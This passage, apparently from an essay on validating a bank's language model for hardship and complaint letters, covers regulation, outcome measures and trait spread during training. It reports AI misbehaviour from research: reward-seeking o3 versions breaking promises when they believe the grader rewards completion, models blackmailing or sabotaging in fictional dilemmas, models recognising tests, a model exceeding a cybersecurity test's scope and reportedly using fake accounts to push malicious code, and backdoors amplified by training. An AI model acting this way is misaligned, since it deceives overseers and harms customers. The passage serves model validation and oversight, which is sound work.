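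This consequence benefits the bank, so it hardly fits SR 26-2's financial definition of model risk. The definition does not specify whose finances count, and a generous reader could include the customers' loss. But the examples from the Federal Reserve and the other two agencies are a bank's own problems, such as financial loss, errors in financial statements and flawed risk management decisions. SR 11-7 also listed damage to the bank's reputation, which gave a validator some grounds to object to a letter that would look bad in a newspaper, but SR 26-2 leaves reputation out.

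This narrow focus is reasonable for a credit score, whose purpose fits in a sentence, because validators are mostly experts in statistics and a bank's board and regulators are better placed to decide what the bank should be trying to do. In preference tuning, however, the labels set part of the purpose. The board approved a model that "drafts replies to complaints and hardship requests" but never considered whether those replies should steer customers towards the cheaper plan.

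Consumer law covers some of the gap. The Dodd-Frank Act bans abusive practices, including taking unreasonable advantage of a customer's lack of understanding, so a regulator could argue that the ban covers the slanted letters. Britain's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, goes further by requiring firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. The insurance claims statutes are narrower, because a letter can comply with them and still discourage the claimant from asking for a review.

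Even where the law applies, a lawyer who reads letters one at a time will probably miss the steering, because each letter is accurate and the slant shows only across many of them. The validator could ask readers from outside the bank which option each of 500 letters recommends. If they name the cheaper plan for 80% of the letters, but debt advisers would recommend it to only 45% of those customers, the bank has a problem that no absolute limit in its rubric would catch.

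### No outside result to compare with

A bank can check a credit score against whether the borrower later defaults, but no later event shows whether a language model's letter was good. The bank has several partial substitutes, and each can mislead in its own way.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about the letters | Errors that customers notice | Customers rarely complain about an option they never heard of |
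| Ombudsman decisions | Whether an outsider thinks the bank treated a customer fairly | Few customers go that far, and they differ from the rest |
| Redress the bank pays | The cost of faults the bank has accepted | It falls if the bank accepts fewer faults |
| Arrears six months later | Whether customers recovered | Jobs and interest rates affect it more than letters do |

Ombudsman decisions are probably the best of these, because the person deciding had no part in the labels. But the bank's letters affect how many cases reach the ombudsman. Suppose 1% of customers go to the ombudsman when their letter mentions it, and 0.1% go when it doesn't. If the share of the bank's 150,000 complaint replies that mention the ombudsman falls from 98% to 80%, referrals fall from about 1,470 a year to 1,230. A manager who sees 16% fewer cases might think the new model has improved the letters, when it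 has made them worse.

When a model changes every quarter, later outcomes also arrive too late to assess a release before it is replaced. The six-month results for a March release come in September, after two more releases. They can still reveal faults that all three releases share, and most faults in the rubric would be shared.

The bank can get better evidence by asking customers directly. Six months after the letters, an independent adviser could call 400 hardship customers, explain every form of relief that was available, and ask which they would have chosen. If 60 would have chosen differently because the letter left them unaware of an option, the rate is 15%, or about 7,500 of the 50,000 hardship customers a year. At twenty minutes each, the calls take 133 hours. Hindsight will affect the answers, since a customer whose finances got worse may blame the letter. The bank should therefore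 ask the same questions of customers who received the fixed template.

The bank should not use any of these measures as a training reward. A model rewarded for low complaint numbers could learn to write letters that discourage complaints, and the bank would lose one of its few independent checks.

### Good scores and what the model aims at

Suppose the tuned model lists every form of relief in all 400 test letters. The test can't show whether the model learned to tell customers their options or to satisfy whatever scores its letters, because either would produce the same letters. If it learned the latter, its behaviour could change when its letters aren't scored.

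Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell such models apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes is rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. The team, from OpenAI and the safety research organisation Apollo Research, took saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They changed each version's beliefs by training one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents in which the reverse is true.

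The test required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a coding task it could complete by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards completion | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

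The late version looks very honest or very dishonest depending on what it believes about the grader. A validator who tested it only while it believed the grader valued honesty would have reported a 9% failure rate.

The team found a similar trend for harmless matters of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. The increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. To check the method, the team trained three models, each to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most tests, but was less reliable for the model trained to please users. This is good evidence that training increased reward-seeking in this run, but it comes mostly from coding and from versions that OpenAI never released in that form.

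### Why unrewarded traits spread

A trait can become more common during training even though nobody rewards it, if it tends to appear in replies that score well. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection:

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly a reply shows the trait, $T$ is the average of $s$ over the model's replies, and $\omega$ is the factor by which one training update multiplies a reply's probability. The covariance is positive if the replies that become more probable also tend to show the trait.

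Suppose 20% of the invented bank's drafts omit a form of relief. The reward favours short letters, and drafts with the omission are usually shorter, so an update makes them 10% more probable, giving them an $\omega$ of 1.1. Because the probabilities must add up to one, the other drafts' average $\omega$ must be 0.975. The share with the omission rises to 0.2 × 1.1 = 22%, and the covariance is this increase, 0.02. If nine more updates change the odds by the same ratio, the share reaches about 46%, although nothing in the rubric rewards omissions.

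The equation accounts for a change between two versions of a model but doesn't predict where training will end. Forecasting may be possible in some cases. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a formula of the same family, based on how common a behaviour is before reinforcement learning and how much the reward favours it. With a constant fitted on one run, its predicted reward gains correlated with the actual gains at 0.79 across 318 runs.

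Soubki and colleagues also showed the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic with a user's hint in each prompt and rewarded only correct answers. The trained model followed almost every wrong hint in one of three runs when the hints were right 50% of the time, and in two of three runs at both 75% and 90%. This didn't happen with less accurate hints or with no hints.

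The invented bank could easily create the same conditions. If most customers state their arrears correctly, and a program rewards drafts that give the right figure, the model can score well by copying the customer's figure. It would also confirm the mistakes of customers who have misread their statements. The model would appear accurate on ordinary test letters, so the validator should include some in which the customer is wrong. The bank could also subtract points for unwanted traits, as Soubki and colleagues suggest, but that works only for traits somebody has thought of.

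Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait such as reward-seeking more common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task. Doing whatever the grader scores highly is such a strategy, whereas adding sympathetic phrases raises the score only in letters. Because the bank trains on one task and a frontier developer trains on a huge variety, this reasoning implies that the bank should worry less about general reward-seeking and more about narrow habits, such as omitting relief.

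### Training on the test

When a validator finds a fault, the obvious fix is to train the model on similar cases. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic on a much more serious fault, as described in *Teaching Claude Why*. In fictional dilemmas, some of the company's models would blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime to reach a goal. They further trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets and measured how often it misbehaved in these dilemmas.

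| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that discuss ethics and values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | 1% |

Showing the reasons for good behaviour helped a lot, while showing only the behaviour helped surprisingly little. But training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, and Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude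 Opus 4.5. The model trained on the advice data, which resembled the tests much less, did best on a broader assessment.

For the invented bank, this means testing a fix on more than fresh letters of the same kind. Suppose the validator finds that replies about job loss omit the payment holiday, and the developers add 300 pairs about job loss. The next test should include letters about divorce, illness and reduced hours, where the same fault may remain. The bank could also try training the model to attach a note for staff explaining why each form of relief does or doesn't suit the customer. Nobody appears to have tested this for customer letters, but it follows the approach that worked at Anthropic, and the notes would help staff check the drafts.

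Alignment training sometimes carries over to situations it didn't cover. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, replicated an OpenAI result on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, where rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved behaviour in areas outside the training data, but they got much weaker results on other models. Gao and Wolitzky (2026), in *Training for Alignment*, offer an economic theory in which training in some situations changes an agent's bias, and so its choices in others. If the trainer wants a result that holds however the bias might change, then under certain assumptions any expected carry-over has no value. A cautious bank would therefore choose its preference pairs from the kinds of letter where mistakes hurt customers most, and not rely on improvements elsewhere.

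It is also hard to predict what else a given set of preference pairs will change. In one experiment, researchers trained models to show more or less of each of 24 behavioural tendencies, measured the effect on the others, and invited forecasts of the results. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) reports that the best forecasts scored only about 0.3 to 0.36, on a scale where 0 means no information and about 0.85 was the highest achievable score. Because forecasts are this weak, the bank has to measure side effects.

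### Models that recognise tests

Validators normally assume that a model behaves the same in testing as in use, but some advanced models can tell when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues found this even in tests for reward-seeking, where a model reasoned that it should favour users because graders would reward that choice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

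Experts with deep access to a model can disagree about why it behaves well in a test. After one of Anthropic's models took actions outside the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test, the company and the UK's AI Security Institute both investigated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the company's analysis. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation.

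A small model that sees one letter at a time has less opportunity to recognise a test and less ability to act on it. But the bank can easily make tests resemble real use. The validator can run the same 400 realistic letters from fictional customers through both the live system and the test software. If the model omits a form of relief in 32 of the live drafts but only 16 of the test drafts, the cause is more likely to be a different prompt or sampling setting than deliberate behaviour by the model. In either case, the test results don't describe the letters that customers receive.

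### How much applies to a small tuned model

The o3 results come from a very large model after extensive reinforcement learning. The invented bank tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 preference pairs using DPO, in which no grader scores the model's own attempts during training. Reward-seeking, as Højmark and colleagues define it, also requires a model to have some representation of a grader. Such brief tuning seems unlikely to create a strong tendency to seek reward.

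Some direct evidence suggests that the effect doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, did not reproduce it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. One small replication on one model isn't conclusive, but Olmo is closer than o3 to what a bank would download.

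The bank's model could still inherit the tendency from its base model. On one coding-style test, Højmark and colleagues measured an average shift towards the grader's preference of 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b and 2 points in another, Kimi K2.5. In versions trained to exploit flaws in their tests, the shifts rose to 86 and 15 points. Both models are much larger than the bank's, but the difference between them suggests that the choice of base model matters.

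Earlier training also affects what a model learns from the bank's data. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. A validator who approved the 5,000 pairs for one base model therefore can't assume that they will have the same effect on another.

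On balance, the frontier results give a small bank good reason to distrust a clean test score, but they are only weak evidence that its letter model is scheming. The half-billion-parameter experiment on hints is the most relevant because it shows that even a tiny model with a correct reward can learn the wrong rule. The tests described earlier for emergent misalignment are worth running because fairly small data sets can cause it. A bank that used long reinforcement learning runs, or gave a large reasoning model access to customers' accounts, would need to take the o3 results much more seriously.

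### One base model at many firms

Of the six financial systems compared earlier, three have at least one version built on a Gemma model. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and the versions differ, but many firms could plausibly choose from the same few model families. A shared fault could then harm customers of all those firms.

Suppose 20 banks tune the same base model, and all 20 tuned models contain a fault that appears in 0.02% of letters. If each bank sends 200,000 letters a year, their customers receive about 800 bad ones. Each bank tests 3,000 letters. The chance that a bank finds no bad letters is $(1-0.0002)^{3000}$, or about 55%, so on average 11 banks find none. Six or seven find just one, which they could easily dismiss as a one-off. If the banks pooled their 60,000 tests, they would find about 12 bad letters, enough for someone to notice a pattern.

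Shared faults also remove a customer's chance of better treatment elsewhere. People in financial difficulty often owe money to several lenders. If three lenders each independently omitted a form of relief from 5% of letters, all three would omit it for the same customer about once in 8,000 cases, but this would rise to once in 20 if the same feature of the customer's writing triggered the omission at all three.

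A clean test of the base model does not rule out a problem later. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, found that a planted flaw that almost never appeared before reinforcement learning could become common during it, even when nobody had tampered with the reward or the data used at that stage. If someone planted such a flaw in a popular base model, many firms could each strengthen it while following their own procedures correctly.

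Under SR 26-2, a bank assesses aggregate risk only across its own models, so it has no way to learn that 19 other banks use the same base model.

A common base model also has advantages. More people test a popular model, researchers publish its weaknesses, and one good fix can help every user. Twenty obscure models, each with a different fault, might well harm more customers in total. Requiring firms to use different models would therefore be a poor remedy. Sharing information would be cheaper and probably more useful.

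Supervisors are best placed to organise this because they see many firms. Exhibit C in the NAIC's draft supplement already has insurers name a model's developer, so a regulator who added the exact base version could count how many insurers depend on each version. A shared list of faults, like the public lists of software security flaws, would let a bank report that a given version drops the ombudsman paragraph from replies to long letters. Firms may fear that a report will help a plaintiff or embarrass them, so the list would work better if it described the fault and the model without naming the firm.

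### Audits, interpretability and customers' representatives

An alignment audit looks for objectives that a model has learned but that do not show in ordinary use. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective by analysing the training data, trying to provoke revealing behaviour, and inspecting the model's internal activity. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model and had no access to its parameters or training data, failed to find it.

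This result favours firms that tune open models, because they have the parameters and their own tuning data, though rarely the base model's training data. But the teams were expert researchers examining a model that did have a hidden objective. If a bank's auditors find nothing, the model may have no hidden objective, or they may have missed one.

The bank can plant faults itself to estimate how much a clean result is worth. A developer could make five copies of the letter model and train two of them to leave out the payment holiday whenever a customer mentions a lawyer. The validator would receive all five without knowing how many have a fault or what it is. If she finds neither faulty copy, her clean report on the real model is weak evidence. Training a small copy takes hours, so the exercise mostly takes up the validator's time. A bank that can make only one of the additions discussed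 here should probably choose this one, since it tests the validation process as well as the model.

Interpretability checks examine a model's internal activity instead of its replies. SR 26-2 already mentions "interpretability measures" as a practical alternative where a model's theory is hard to evaluate. Soubki and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into thousands of separate features, to follow 15 features of a small Qwen model during training. Their equation closely predicted how the features changed. But they froze the part of the model they were measuring, which a bank normally wouldn't do, and they didn't need to know what the features meant.

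The invented bank can most realistically use the model's features to decide what to check more closely. For example, if a feature that is active on text about legal rights becomes much weaker after tuning, the validator can read more letters on that subject. More ambitious tools are still at the research stage, so a bank should not make a release depend on them. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) sets out a plan for an AI system that could answer questions about another model, including whether it has an objective it would not disclose.

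Neither audits nor interpretability can determine whether the bank's purpose is fair. The bank needs somebody who can speak for customers to judge that. A debt adviser meets two of the three conditions for effective challenge, since she understands hardship and does not depend on the complaints team for her career. She lacks the third, the standing to get the model changed, unless the bank gives it to her. The bank could let her delay a release until the risk committee has replied to her objections in writing, and publish the number of objections it overruled. An adviser who helped write the rubric should not take this role, for the same reason that the rubric's other authors can't validate it.

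The adviser should start by reading the purpose statement and asking who would lose money if the model worked exactly as intended, a question a technical validator would seldom raise. She could then read 100 letters alongside the customers' circumstances. This would take a few days for each major release. Over time, she may grow used to the bank's way of thinking, or hesitate to criticise a client that pays her charity, so the bank should change advisers every few years. One adviser also can't represent every customer, and she would be no better than anyone else at finding a rare trigger.

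### The difficulty of assurance for a developer

Anthropic has far more alignment researchers than any bank, complete records of its models' training, and a strong incentive to show that the models are safe. Its August risk report argues that the risk of serious harm from misaligned models is low. The argument relies on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unknown misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known misalignment.

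METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, assessed the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

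The review also had limits that a bank validator would recognise. Jurkovic and colleagues described it as relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, although it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions. A bank that let the head of complaints veto the validation report would struggle to claim effective challenge.

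The invented bank has much less to prove. It doesn't need to show that its letter model could never contribute to a catastrophe, and a few hundred people can read a meaningful share of the letters if necessary. But METR's reason for agreeing that the risk was low is useful to the bank too. If nobody can confidently establish a model's aims, the bank gets more dependable protection by limiting what the model can do. It can keep the model from sending letters, changing accounts or deciding who gets relief, and have ordinary software insert the full list of options into every hardship letter. A model with a hidden preference for short letters could still write a cold or confusing paragraph, but it could not remove the payment holiday from the list.
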